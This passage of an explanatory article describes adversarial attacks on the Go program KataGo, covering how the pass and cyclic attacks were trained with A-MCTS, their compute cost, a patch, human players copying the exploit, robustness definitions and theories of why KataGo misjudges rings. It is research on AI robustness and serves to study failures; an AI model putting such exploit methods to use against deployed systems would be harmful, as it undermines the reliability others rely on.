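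The adversary misjudges a move's value if it mispredicts the victim's reply. Suppose the victim's search uncovers the trap, so that the victim answers it correctly 95% of the time. The trap is now worth $0.05 \times 0.98 + 0.95 \times 0.01$, or about 0.06. A-MCTS still values it at 0.93, because it samples the policy network as if the victim didn't search, so the adversary plays the trap even though another move is better.

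### Four ways to predict the victim

Wang and colleagues describe four variants of A-MCTS, which differ in how they predict the victim's reply.

| Variant | Source of the predicted reply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S ("sample") | The victim's policy network | One run of the victim's network for each position where it is the victim's turn |
| A-MCTS-S++ | The victim's policy network, averaged over rotated and mirrored boards | Up to 8 times as much for simulating the victim |
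| A-MCTS-R ("recursive") | A new tree search by a simulated victim | Multiplied by the number of visits that the simulated victim uses |
| A-MCTS-VM ("victim model") | A copy of the victim's network, retrained on its moves against the adversary | Same as A-MCTS-S during play, plus the retraining |

A-MCTS-S and A-MCTS-S++ both treat the victim as a player that doesn't search. A-MCTS-S++ also averages the victim's policy over several symmetric versions of the board, as KataGo does by default when it plays without search, and at the root of the tree when it searches. KataGo does this because a network may judge a position and its mirror image slightly differently.

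A-MCTS-R can run the same search as the victim if it uses the same settings, but the search is partly random, so the real victim may choose a different move. Running the search of a victim with 4,096 visits would make every move take thousands of times more computation.

A-MCTS-VM assumes that the victim's past moves against the adversary help predict its future ones. It could learn the effects of the victim's search without running that search. But starting from a copy of the victim's network requires its weights, which gray-box access does not provide. An attacker could train a predictor from scratch, as Bui, Mai and Nguyen did with their imitator for humanoids, but Wang and colleagues expect this to take far more data in Go. They leave the idea to future work.

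Both adversaries trained with A-MCTS-S. By the end of the curriculum, the adversary was playing a victim that searched with 131,072 visits, while the adversary's own search simulated a victim that didn't search at all. This worked, which is a little surprising. One likely reason is that the simulated replies matter only inside the search tree. At the edge of the tree, the adversary relies on its value network, which has learned from the results of real games against victims that search.

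### What a better prediction is worth

A-MCTS-R showed its clearest benefit with the pass attack, which the adversary had learned only against victims without search. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games with A-MCTS-S and 88% with A-MCTS-R. Giving A-MCTS-S more visits did not raise its win rate, so in this case the adversary needed to predict the victim's moves better. When KataGo used 16 visits, even A-MCTS-R won only 8%.

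Results for the cyclic attack depend on how much training the adversary had. An earlier version, whose curriculum had reached only 256 visits, won every test game with A-MCTS-R and did worse with A-MCTS-S++. The final version did so well with A-MCTS-S that A-MCTS-R brought no improvement against victims with up to 128 visits. A-MCTS-R, which fully simulates the victim, took too much compute to test against stronger victims.

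Wrong predictions of KataGo's moves contributed to some of the adversary's losses. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, examined ten games that the adversary had lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring-shaped group at once or on its next turn, but it let the group escape. In some of these cases, the search had predicted that KataGo would keep ignoring the danger, so the capture did not seem urgent, but KataGo was about to defend. With A-MCTS-R, the adversary found the right move.

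Wang and colleagues then looked at 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. The adversary lost nine, five of them after blundering from a winning position. The researchers went back to the last winning position in each of those five games and let the adversary choose again with A-MCTS-R, keeping its own search at 600 visits. The adversary found the right move with 10 simulated victim visits in two positions, and needed 100, 10,000 and 100,000 in the other three. In each position, it also chose that move at every higher setting.

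Five positions are a small sample, and they all come from games that the adversary lost. They show that A-MCTS-R can repair blunders, but not whether it would introduce new ones in games that the adversary would have won. A test on whole games gave similar but less clear results. A weaker version of the adversary played sets of 48 games against KataGo with 8,192 visits. It tended to win more as it simulated more victim visits, though its win rate sometimes dipped.

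A rough simulation may provide much of the benefit. Simulating 100 victim visits would have fixed three of the five blunders. It adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, far fewer than the million visits the victim uses. Wang and colleagues recommend this approach for future attacks on victims that search heavily.

More search by the adversary, however, did not help. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and going beyond 600 may have hurt. Wang and colleagues infer that its strategy gains nothing from looking further ahead. The inaccurate prediction could also be the cause, since a deeper tree relies more on simulated replies and less on the value network. Comparing the two searches at high visit counts could separate these explanations, but it would take a lot of compute.

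The adversary needs some search to win most of its games. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against a hardened KataGo, and the adversary won 81% of its games with 600 visits per move but only 13% with no search. Its network alone had therefore learned enough of the attack to win sometimes without predicting any particular reply.

### What the attacks cost

Wang and colleagues measure compute in V100 GPU-days, each equal to one Nvidia V100 graphics processor running for a day. The last row of the table gives the compute per game.

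| | Pass attack | Cyclic attack | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 91,800 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| V100 GPU-days | 20.4 | 2,223 | at least 15,881 |
| Share of KataGo's compute | 0.13% | 14% | |
| GPU time per game | 19 seconds | 190 seconds | at least 24 seconds |

The figure for KataGo's training compute is an estimate. Its developers documented 6,730 GPU-days for an earlier stage of training. The network under attack had trained on about 2.4 times as much data in total, so Wang and colleagues scaled up the compute in proportion. They regard the result as a lower bound because the later data came from larger networks with more search. Tseng and colleagues later put the total at 21,681 GPU-days, which would reduce the cyclic attack's training compute to 10% of KataGo's.

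Each game used to train the cyclic attack took, on average, about eight times as much compute as one of KataGo's training games. Playing the games takes up nearly all the compute used in training, and the compute per game rises in proportion to the victim's visits. In the later part of its own training, KataGo used at most about 1,500 visits per move. At the end of the curriculum, the victim used 131,072, or 87 times as many. The pass attack avoided this extra compute because its victims never searched.

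The games that took the most compute came late in training. The project's web page *Cyclic attack* lists 545 million training steps for the finished adversary, and its companion page *Human games* lists 34.1 million for the pass attack. In its first 498 million steps, the cyclic adversary played no victim with more than 256 visits, so all the stages above that level fell within the last 9% of training.

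After 1,206 GPU-days of training, or 7.6% of KataGo's compute, the adversary already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, a moderate amount of search. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days of training raised this to only 96%.

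## How do the pass attack and the cyclic attack beat KataGo?

The pass attack wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early, and the cyclic attack wins by capturing a huge group of stones that KataGo could have saved.

### The pass attack

In the pass attack, the adversary takes one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and places a few weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and the scoring program counts the board with the weak stones still on it.

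*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains the scoring of one such game. The adversary's stray stones could live if KataGo stopped defending, so the rules leave them on the board. The empty space around them touches stones of both colours, so it counts for neither player, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

The table works through an example with invented numbers, in which KataGo plays White and receives 6.5 points of komi.

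| Part of the board | If KataGo first captures the stray stones | If both players pass now |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary's corner, 116 points | 116 to the adversary | 116 to the adversary |
| KataGo's 35 stones | 35 to KataGo | 35 to KataGo |
| The adversary's 11 stray stones | 11 to KataGo | 11 to the adversary |
| 199 empty points around them | 199 to KataGo | Nobody's |
| Komi | 6.5 to KataGo | 6.5 to KataGo |
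| Result | KataGo wins by 135.5 | The adversary wins by 85.5 |

Wang and colleagues report that in real games the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048, or 99.9%, against KataGo without search. In another 250 games that they examined more closely, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and kept playing and won in the other three. After KataGo's last move, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game. On average, KataGo predicted that it would win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.3.

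The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score of these games with a typical error of under 2 points, compared with about 223 points for KataGo's network. Neural networks can therefore judge such positions correctly. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network fails because the positions look nothing like those in its self-play games.

The attack also works best against the network it was trained to beat. As training went on, the adversary's win rate against an older KataGo network it had beaten earlier fell to around 22%, even though that network is weaker. An adversary trained against the older network did worse against the newer one.

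A small amount of search stops the pass attack. Even when the adversary fully simulated KataGo's search, it won only 8% of games at 16 visits and could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more. Search helps because once it tries a pass followed by an opponent's pass, the game in the search tree is over, and the search uses the actual result instead of the value network's estimate. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits, so the pass attack never beat a superhuman player.

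### Does the pass attack only exploit a technicality?

Two humans would agree that the stray stones on the final board are dead and that KataGo has won, so many Go players dismissed the result when it first appeared. In an online discussion, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, some argued that the researchers had made KataGo play under rules it had not trained on.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained with and was set to use. KataGo trains on a variety of rule sets, and its network receives the current rules as part of its input. The rules in these matches were at least as common in training as any others. KataGo's developer estimated their share at between a few percent and 20%, depending on which minor variations count as the same rules. The researchers had also switched off KataGo's optional features for behaving more like a human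 opponent, including one that encourages it to pass when the game looks decided.

Go programmers often use a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules that is close to the Chinese rules, according to the University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*.

One critic in the online discussion withdrew his objection after checking the details. KataGo's training rules don't require a player to capture dead stones inside a completely safe group, but KataGo's groups in the published games were not completely safe, so it would have lost under its training rules too. Another participant pointed out that KataGo stops passing when it searches more, which it would have no reason to do if it were simply playing by human rules.

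Wang argued that KataGo's training had taught it to avoid this failure, because the network learns to imitate the search and the search avoids the losing pass. A critic answered that this works only if such positions come up often enough in training, and they may be very rare. He added that the policy network's job is to suggest moves for the search, and hardly anyone runs KataGo with so little search. Teaching the network to spot these positions might weaken it elsewhere without helping in normal play.

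According to the same discussion, KataGo's developer could get the policy network to favour the losing pass, but could not reproduce the pass in the published positions once even a tiny amount of search was used. Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to real matches, and in the revised results the attack also weakens quickly as search increases.

The pass attack therefore exposes a real failure of KataGo's network, but it is weak evidence about the program as people use it. In defense of the attack, Gleave, McLean and colleagues fairly point out that KataGo does not model how humans play, so it is largely luck that its early passes would be harmless in a human game. They also suggest that the weakness may have lasted for years because no human opponent could benefit from it.

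### Forbidding KataGo to pass

Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it may pass only when it has no legal move outside its own "pass-alive" territory. A group is pass-alive if it survives even when its owner always passes, and pass-alive territory is roughly the space that such groups securely enclose. When the rule forbids passing, the patch sets the probability of a pass to zero after the search has finished.

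It also forbids KataGo to play inside its own pass-alive territory. Without this rule, a program that could not pass might fill its own liberties until it lost the territory.

The pass attack lost all 1,600 test games against the patched KataGo, which confirms that KataGo had been losing because it passed too early. The patch makes KataGo slightly weaker: the patched program won 45.6% of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 46.1% with 2,048 visits each. The patch also makes KataGo keep playing long after a game is decided, which frustrates human opponents.

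The patch also creates the weakness in seki that one adversary learned to exploit. Wang and colleagues show a position where Black, played by KataGo with 128 visits, is ahead and the only unsettled area is a seki in one corner. The seki has two empty points, and whoever plays on one lets the opponent capture by playing on the other. The unpatched KataGo passes and eventually wins by 8.5 points. The patched KataGo has to move, so it plays on one of the two points, loses its stones and then loses the game by 25.5 points.

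### Could a much simpler opponent do the same?

Wang and colleagues wrote four simple scripts to see how much skill these attacks take. "Edge" plays random moves as close to the edge as it can. "Spiral" fills the same area in a fixed anticlockwise order. "Random" plays any legal move. "Mirror Go", an old trick among human players, copies the opponent's last move reflected across a diagonal. All four pass if KataGo has just passed and they would win if the game ended there.

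Edge won 45% of its games as White against the unpatched KataGo without search. An older KataGo network lost every game to Edge and to Random. An opponent can therefore exploit KataGo's early passing almost by accident. However, the scripts usually won only because of komi, the 6.5 extra points given to White, and they almost never won as Black. Stray stones across the board may leave both players with few points beyond their own stones, so komi can decide the game. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

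None of the scripts did well once KataGo had 4 visits, and none did well against the patched version, though Mirror Go won very occasionally. The adversary needed a more elaborate strategy to beat the patched KataGo consistently.

### A game of the cyclic attack

Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a typical game, which readers can replay on the project's *Game analysis* page. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, and a version of the adversary from late in its training played White with 600.

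The adversary played poor, unusual moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a human in a high-level match would have had a large advantage from there.

At move 20, the adversary began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards, but it served as bait. The adversary played most of its other stones on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the attack later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that ignoring moves there can seem safe.

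KataGo's stones surrounded the bait. At move 74, the adversary started using its "dead" stones to trap the KataGo stones around them. Over more than 100 moves, it closed in on KataGo's group in the top left, which had by then formed a ring. The adversary had stones inside the ring and surrounded it from the outside. A ring can escape by capturing some of the stones that surround it or by connecting to a safe group. Otherwise the adversary can fill the ring's remaining liberties and capture the whole ring.

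KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine judges that the saving moves were easy and that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found one, but KataGo played elsewhere. The adversary's move 189 made the capture unavoidable, and the adversary won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

The adversary usually wins or loses by a lot because it gives up most of the board to set the trap. *Cyclic attack* lists ten sample games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, of which the adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. The attack also needs room. The adversary managed to set up rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and it won only on those sizes.

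### How much does search help KataGo?

The table gives the finished adversary's results. It always used 600 visits, however many KataGo had.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
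| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary's results against the original KataGo show that it does not depend on odd behaviour caused by the patch, even though it trained only against patched versions in this run.

More search clearly helps KataGo, since the attack's win rate falls from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% at 10 million. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so their margins of error exceed 10 percentage points, and they don't establish that 10 million visits protect KataGo better than 1 million. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers also ran the 10-million-visit search on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make a program weaker for a given number of visits. Even so, 10 million visits is far more than anyone would use in practice, because it can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

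Part of the fall may occur because the adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, rather than because KataGo defends better. To separate the two effects, Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. When the researchers raised the search to 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten, so more search does help it defend better.

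KataGo did much worse in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits. Even with 1 billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. These positions are probably harder than most, because they come from games in which a heavy search had already failed, but they suggest that no practical amount of search would make KataGo safe.

The adversary partly makes up for KataGo's search by setting longer traps. At around 220 million training steps, it was winning with a different method, getting KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by stones that KataGo could capture at once. KataGo then filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and the adversary captured everything. Until just before the capture, KataGo could usually still save the group, and when it searched with 4,096 visits, it almost always did.

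From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly used rings, and towards the end of training its rings took longer to capture. Pelrine counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the capture in 25 of the adversary's wins at each of two settings. The average was 6.4 moves against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 for the finished adversary against KataGo with 10 million visits. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, because with more search KataGo would avoid the shorter traps, and those games would not count as wins for the adversary.

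### What the two programs predict during a game

In games it loses, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of KataGo's win predictions over many games in which it played the adversary with 4,096 visits. They used the prediction loss $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual winner. A prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69 whoever wins. If KataGo gives itself a 99% chance of winning and then loses the game, $q$ is 0.01 and the prediction loss is 4.6. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's prediction loss stayed well above its level in ordinary self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

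In some games the estimate swings back and forth before it settles. *Game analysis* gives the figures for one game that KataGo played with 4,096 visits.

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273. The swings in KataGo's estimates came during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone and must play elsewhere before they can recapture. A ko can change who is winning within a few moves, so some of the swings may reflect real changes in the position. But the adversary's estimates generally change much more slowly than KataGo's and are less confident.

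### How the adversary loses

In all ten games mentioned earlier that the adversary lost, it had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it let a trapped ring escape, partly because it mispredicted KataGo's replies. The adversary may also misjudge rings itself, or be too weak at Go to capture them reliably.

In the other six games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture the ring, because KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have recognised the danger, or it may have saved the ring by accident, since Pelrine notes that most of these moves were also ordinary ways to finish a game with a big lead.

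## If a novice can beat the adversary, is KataGo still superhuman?

Tony Wang, one of the researchers who trained the adversaries, is a Go novice. *Human games* records that he beat the finished cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, playing once with each colour. He beat the pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points. So a novice can beat an adversary that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals.

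Because four games by one person are weak evidence, Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. It played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then continue upwards from 1 dan, so a 17-kyu player knows the basics but would lose to most people who play regularly.

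In all these games, the adversary's search predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, as it had in training. Humans don't play like KataGo, so many of the predictions must have been wrong, and the adversary may have played worse than it could have. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary also does poorly against some versions of KataGo, but they did not test this. The loop holds even if better predictions would have helped, because treating every opponent as KataGo is part of how this adversary plays. The wrong predictions matter only for the claim that the adversary is bad at Go in general.

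### How strong is KataGo?

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength indirectly, through a chain of other programs. They used Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into an expected win rate. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win a share

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of their games. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91%.

The chain starts with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source program in the style of AlphaZero. An early version of it won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

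| Player | How the estimate was made | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Best human at the time | Published rating | 3,845 |
| ELF OpenGo, early version, 80,000 visits | Assumed to beat the best human at least 90% of the time | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final version, 80,000 visits | 150 points stronger than the early version | 4,395 |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 80,000 visits | At least equal to ELF OpenGo when both used 1,600 visits | 4,395 |
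| KataGo's 2019 network, 1,600 visits | 834 points weaker with less search | 3,561 |
| The KataGo network under attack, no search | Won 27 of 3,200 games against the player above | 2,738 |
| The same network, 8 visits | 325 points stronger than without search | 3,063 |
| The same network, 512 visits | 1,762 points stronger than without search | 4,500 |

On this scale, KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 visits. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold at 64 visits for a later network.

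The 90% in the second row is partly a guess. ELF OpenGo's 20 wins out of 20 are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, and its four professional opponents ranked only 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. If it beat the best human only 83% of the time, its lead would be 277 points instead of 400, and every program in the table would drop by about 120. KataGo with 512 visits would still be more than 500 points ahead of any human.

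Results on KGS give a rough check on the figure for KataGo without search. Bots there running a slightly older network without search ranked alongside players from roughly the European top 100. Wang and colleagues warn that people play less seriously online and may cheat by using an AI. Humans can also play the same bot repeatedly until they learn what beats it, which amounts to an informal adversarial attack.

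The chain also depends on ratings being transitive, so that a player who beats a strong opponent is stronger still. The adversary violates this assumption. KataGo with 4,096 visits should rate above 4,500, and winning 97.3% of games against it adds roughly 620 points. The adversary would then rate above 5,100, more than 1,200 points ahead of the best human, yet it ranked with the novices on KGS. The estimates for KataGo are still reasonable as long as everyone in the chain is trying to play good Go, but they can't predict its results against an opponent that isn't.

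### Does skill make Go transitive?

Wang and colleagues contrast their loop with Czarnecki and colleagues' hypothesis that cycles become rare as skill rises. Data from ordinary play independently support the hypothesis. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform. It measured non-transitivity by the size of "Nash clusters", roughly, sets of strategies that a player at equilibrium would have to mix because none of them beats all the rest. The clusters were largest at middling ratings and shrank towards both the top and the bottom.

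Both findings can be true. The Xiangqi records presumably come from people trying to play well, and hardly anyone would give away most of the board to set a single trap. A similar survey of human Go games would probably have missed the cyclic attack, however many games it covered. The hypothesis also concerns the number of cycles at a given level of strength. This loop connects a player near the top with two near the bottom, so it does not show that strong players often form cycles among themselves.

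Even if the hypothesis is right that comparisons at the top are mostly transitive, the loop shows that a program trained to that level can still be vulnerable to a cycle. An attacker needs only one, and training against a frozen victim can find it even if it is very rare. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves argue that training in such games needs a population of different strategies, and KataGo had trained almost entirely against itself.

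### Other programs and other versions of KataGo

To test whether the weakness was specific to KataGo, Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, with no further training, against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program in the same tradition. ELF OpenGo searched 80,000 positions per move and Leela Zero up to 40,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, so they were probably superhuman too.

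The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but a 17-kyu player should never win such a game. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay from early 2023, Tony Wang calculated that someone who won 3.5% of games against the best human would normally have a rating of about 3,245, enough for the world's top 250. He also confirmed that the adversary's wins came from the cyclic attack.

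The adversary was again at a disadvantage because its search predicted both programs' replies as if they were KataGo. In the same discussion, David Wu, KataGo's developer, gave another reason for the low win rates. He had run Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions, and all three badly misjudged ring-shaped groups, as KataGo did. He thought the programs share the flaw but differ in style, and that some may happen to play moves that interfere with the trap. The adversary had learned to set the trap based on how KataGo usually plays. Wu expected an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to win consistently.

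Transfer is unreliable even between versions of KataGo. As the cyclic adversary got better at beating later checkpoints, it got worse against the first. Pelrine looked at how this early network began to escape, while the adversary was still using the method that came before rings. The network played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, including many unnecessary captures, and some of these happened to save the group under attack, but he found no sign that it detected the danger.

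Human beginners do the same, because they can't tell when a defense is needed. This may partly explain why a novice survives against an adversary that beats KataGo. A strong player, who knows which threats to ignore, gives the adversary more free moves.

### People who learned the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then used the method himself, with no computer help during play. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot on the server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won every time he gave the bot a head start, with handicaps of three, five and nine stones.

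*Human games* also lists nine games that Pelrine played against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. He won six. He also beat both Leela Zero and a newer KataGo network with 100,000 visits. The trained adversary had won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, but that version searched about ten times as much as the one in Pelrine's nine games, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, his results suggest that the adversary's low win rate had more to do with its own rigidity than with any soundness in Leela Zero. Pelrine understood the idea behind the trap and could adapt it to whatever his opponent did.

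Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. They did not need to run the victim's network during the game or train against it. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore develop an exploit on an open program and use it on a closed one.

These players are not novices. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Pelrine is about a 6-dan amateur, comparable to an international master in chess, and most readers could not copy him. But a top professional would expect to beat him in an ordinary game, so he, KataGo and the professionals form a second loop. In this loop, the player who beats KataGo is a strong amateur who knows how to exploit a weakness in it, rather than a machine-made player.

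### The argument over the word

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes its title from the argument that a program isn't superhuman if people can reliably beat it. An earlier title used the word "solved". The author changed it after readers objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out its result under perfect play, which nobody has done for Go.

One commenter still thought the framing was misleading, because people were carrying out a strategy discovered through a KataGo-style training run that used considerable compute. The commenter questioned whether a human should get the credit for that.

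The author answered with an example from chess. Suppose a player prepares for a game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, by studying his games with a computer. The computer finds a refutation of an opening Carlsen likes, and the player uses it successfully. Nobody would say that the computer had beaten Carlsen. The commenter replied that querying a simulator of Carlsen millions of times to train an attack on him would be a borderline case, because with enough help from an engine, the person at the board is no longer really the one playing.

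The author last replied that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning lines, so the computer has to provide a more compact idea that the player can understand and apply in new positions. If a human coach provided that idea, we would call it strategy. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit this way.

The commenter is right that no human champion has faced a search like the one that found the attack. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games against opponents that could not learn from them. Nobody knows what weaknesses a million games against a frozen copy of Carlsen would reveal, and they might well be embarrassing. A champion would also adapt after losing to the same trick a few times, whereas the bot on KGS kept losing to it.

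How an exploit was found doesn't change what happens once people know it. Pelrine had no simulator at the board, and KataGo's weights stay fixed whenever people play it. The kind of mistake also matters, because the gap between KataGo's usual play and its failures is far wider than anything familiar from human champions.

Much of the disagreement disappears if "superhuman" refers to average-case strength, meaning results against the opponents a player normally meets. The rating of 4,500 measures this, and the adversary's wins don't lower it. A professional who had never heard of the cyclic attack would still lose to KataGo. The rating doesn't measure worst-case strength, meaning results against the opponent most able to beat the program. The essay is right that people who call a program superhuman usually mean that no human could reliably beat it, which was false for the programs that Pelrine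 beat.

### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues replace the single word with three definitions that researchers can test separately.

**Human robustness** means not making mistakes that people would avoid. The definition uses a hypothetical all-knowing observer who watches a game and can hand some of the system's decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The system fails if the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. A system that passes is "not just sometimes but consistently superhuman".

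The observer is needed because a human who chose when to step in would have to foresee the system's failures, and one who chose afterwards would have the benefit of hindsight. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's rush to capture stones that are already dead. These captures may spoil a trap, but the beginner loses that protection after learning that they are unnecessary.

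KataGo fails this test because, if the observer stops a game before the ring is lost, an amateur can capture the adversary's stones inside it. The test also avoids the argument about Carlsen and his simulator, since the human only has to defend and needs no secret knowledge. Taken literally, though, the test is so strict that a chess champion who once overlooks a mate in one would also fail it.

The definition of "superhuman" applies only to a specified set of opponents. If it covered every possible opponent, no program could meet it, because one could imagine an opponent that resigns against any human but is unbeatable by programs.

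The **training-compute robustness** of a victim $\pi$, for a given $p$ between 0 and 1, is the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats $\pi$ in at least a fraction $1 - p$ of games while using no more compute per move than $\pi$ does. Researchers can establish only an upper limit, because an attack that needs less compute may always exist. At $p = 0.5$, the robustness is at most the compute needed to train $\pi$, since an identical player would win half the games.

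At $p = 0.03$, the robustness of KataGo with 4,096 visits is at most about 10% of its training compute, because the original cyclic adversary needed no more than that to win 97% of its games. This measure accounts for the compute behind the million games that the commenter objected to, but it can compare KataGo only with other programs, since nobody can run the same search against a person.

**Inference-compute robustness** is the rate at which a system's results against an adversary improve as it gets more computing time. Tseng and colleagues suggest comparing this with how quickly the system improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. By the ratings above, 50 times as much search adds about 834 points to KataGo's rating, enough to win 99% of games against such a copy. Against the cyclic adversary, KataGo's win rate rose only from about 3% to 28% when its search increased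 more than 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits.

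## Why does KataGo fail to see the danger?

Researchers and Go programmers have offered several explanations for why KataGo misjudges rings. Rings may be too rare in training. The network may judge groups by a shortcut that fails on rings, perhaps because of its convolutional design. The search may be too small to correct the network's error, and opponents in self-play may never exploit it. These explanations are compatible, but some have much stronger evidence than others.

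### How rare are rings?

In the comments on the essay *Go has been un-solved*, later renamed *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, not counting rings that are safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Many of the rings that do occur are safe anyway, as Wu explains in a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. A "false" eye is an empty point that looks like an eye but doesn't normally keep a group alive, because the opponent can capture some of the stones around it. In a ring, the stones on both sides of one false eye may also border another, so the opponent can't fill either, and the group lives, a shape called a two-headed dragon. A network that treats every ring as safe will therefore often be right.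 One participant in the thread wondered whether KataGo should also train on toroidal Go, a variant in which opposite edges of the board join up, because rings are more common there.

KataGo's later training supports the idea that it misjudges rings partly because they are rare in self-play. Its developers set a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games to start from positions with rings, and within two months its predictions for many such positions had changed dramatically. The network could evidently learn something about rings once it had enough examples.

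Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Most Go games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, and KataGo still plays well. Wang and colleagues took a position from a game that one of them had played against KataGo and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect any group's liberties, whether any group was alive or dead, or the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Both boards are equally unfamiliar, so the ring itself must matter.

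Unusual positions can cause other failures too. Wang and colleagues built a board by hand on which Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by connecting them and capturing a large white group. Black only has to connect two columns when White plays between them, and otherwise connect any two. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers suspect this is because Black has to follow the rule without a lapse over many moves. KataGo's misjudgment of rings needs a different explanation, because it happens even when one easy move would save the ring.

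### Counting the same liberty twice

Wu's hypothesis explains why rings in particular would cause trouble. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each layer computes its features for a point from the 3-by-3 square around that point in the previous layer. Information about a distant stone has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. (KataGo's network also uses global pooling, which summarises features over the whole board, but a summary of the whole board doesn't show which liberties belong to which group.)

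Wu suggests that the network may count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own, to the north. If it receives a total of three from the east, it passes four to the west. If it receives one from the west, it passes two to the east.

In symbols, let $l_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and let $m_t(i \to j)$ be the total that stone $i$ passes to its neighbour $j$ at layer $t$. The rule is then

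$$m_{t+1}(i \to j) = l_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_t(k \to i)$$

where $k$ runs over the other stones of the group next to $i$. The totals start at zero, and a stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus the totals it receives from all its neighbours.

This rule works on any group shaped like a tree, which can branch but never loops back on itself. For example, a line of 20 stones might have three liberties in total, each touching only one stone. A stone in the middle with no liberties of its own receives a count of some of the liberties from one side and a count of the rest from the other. Once the counts from both ends have arrived, its estimate stays at 3.

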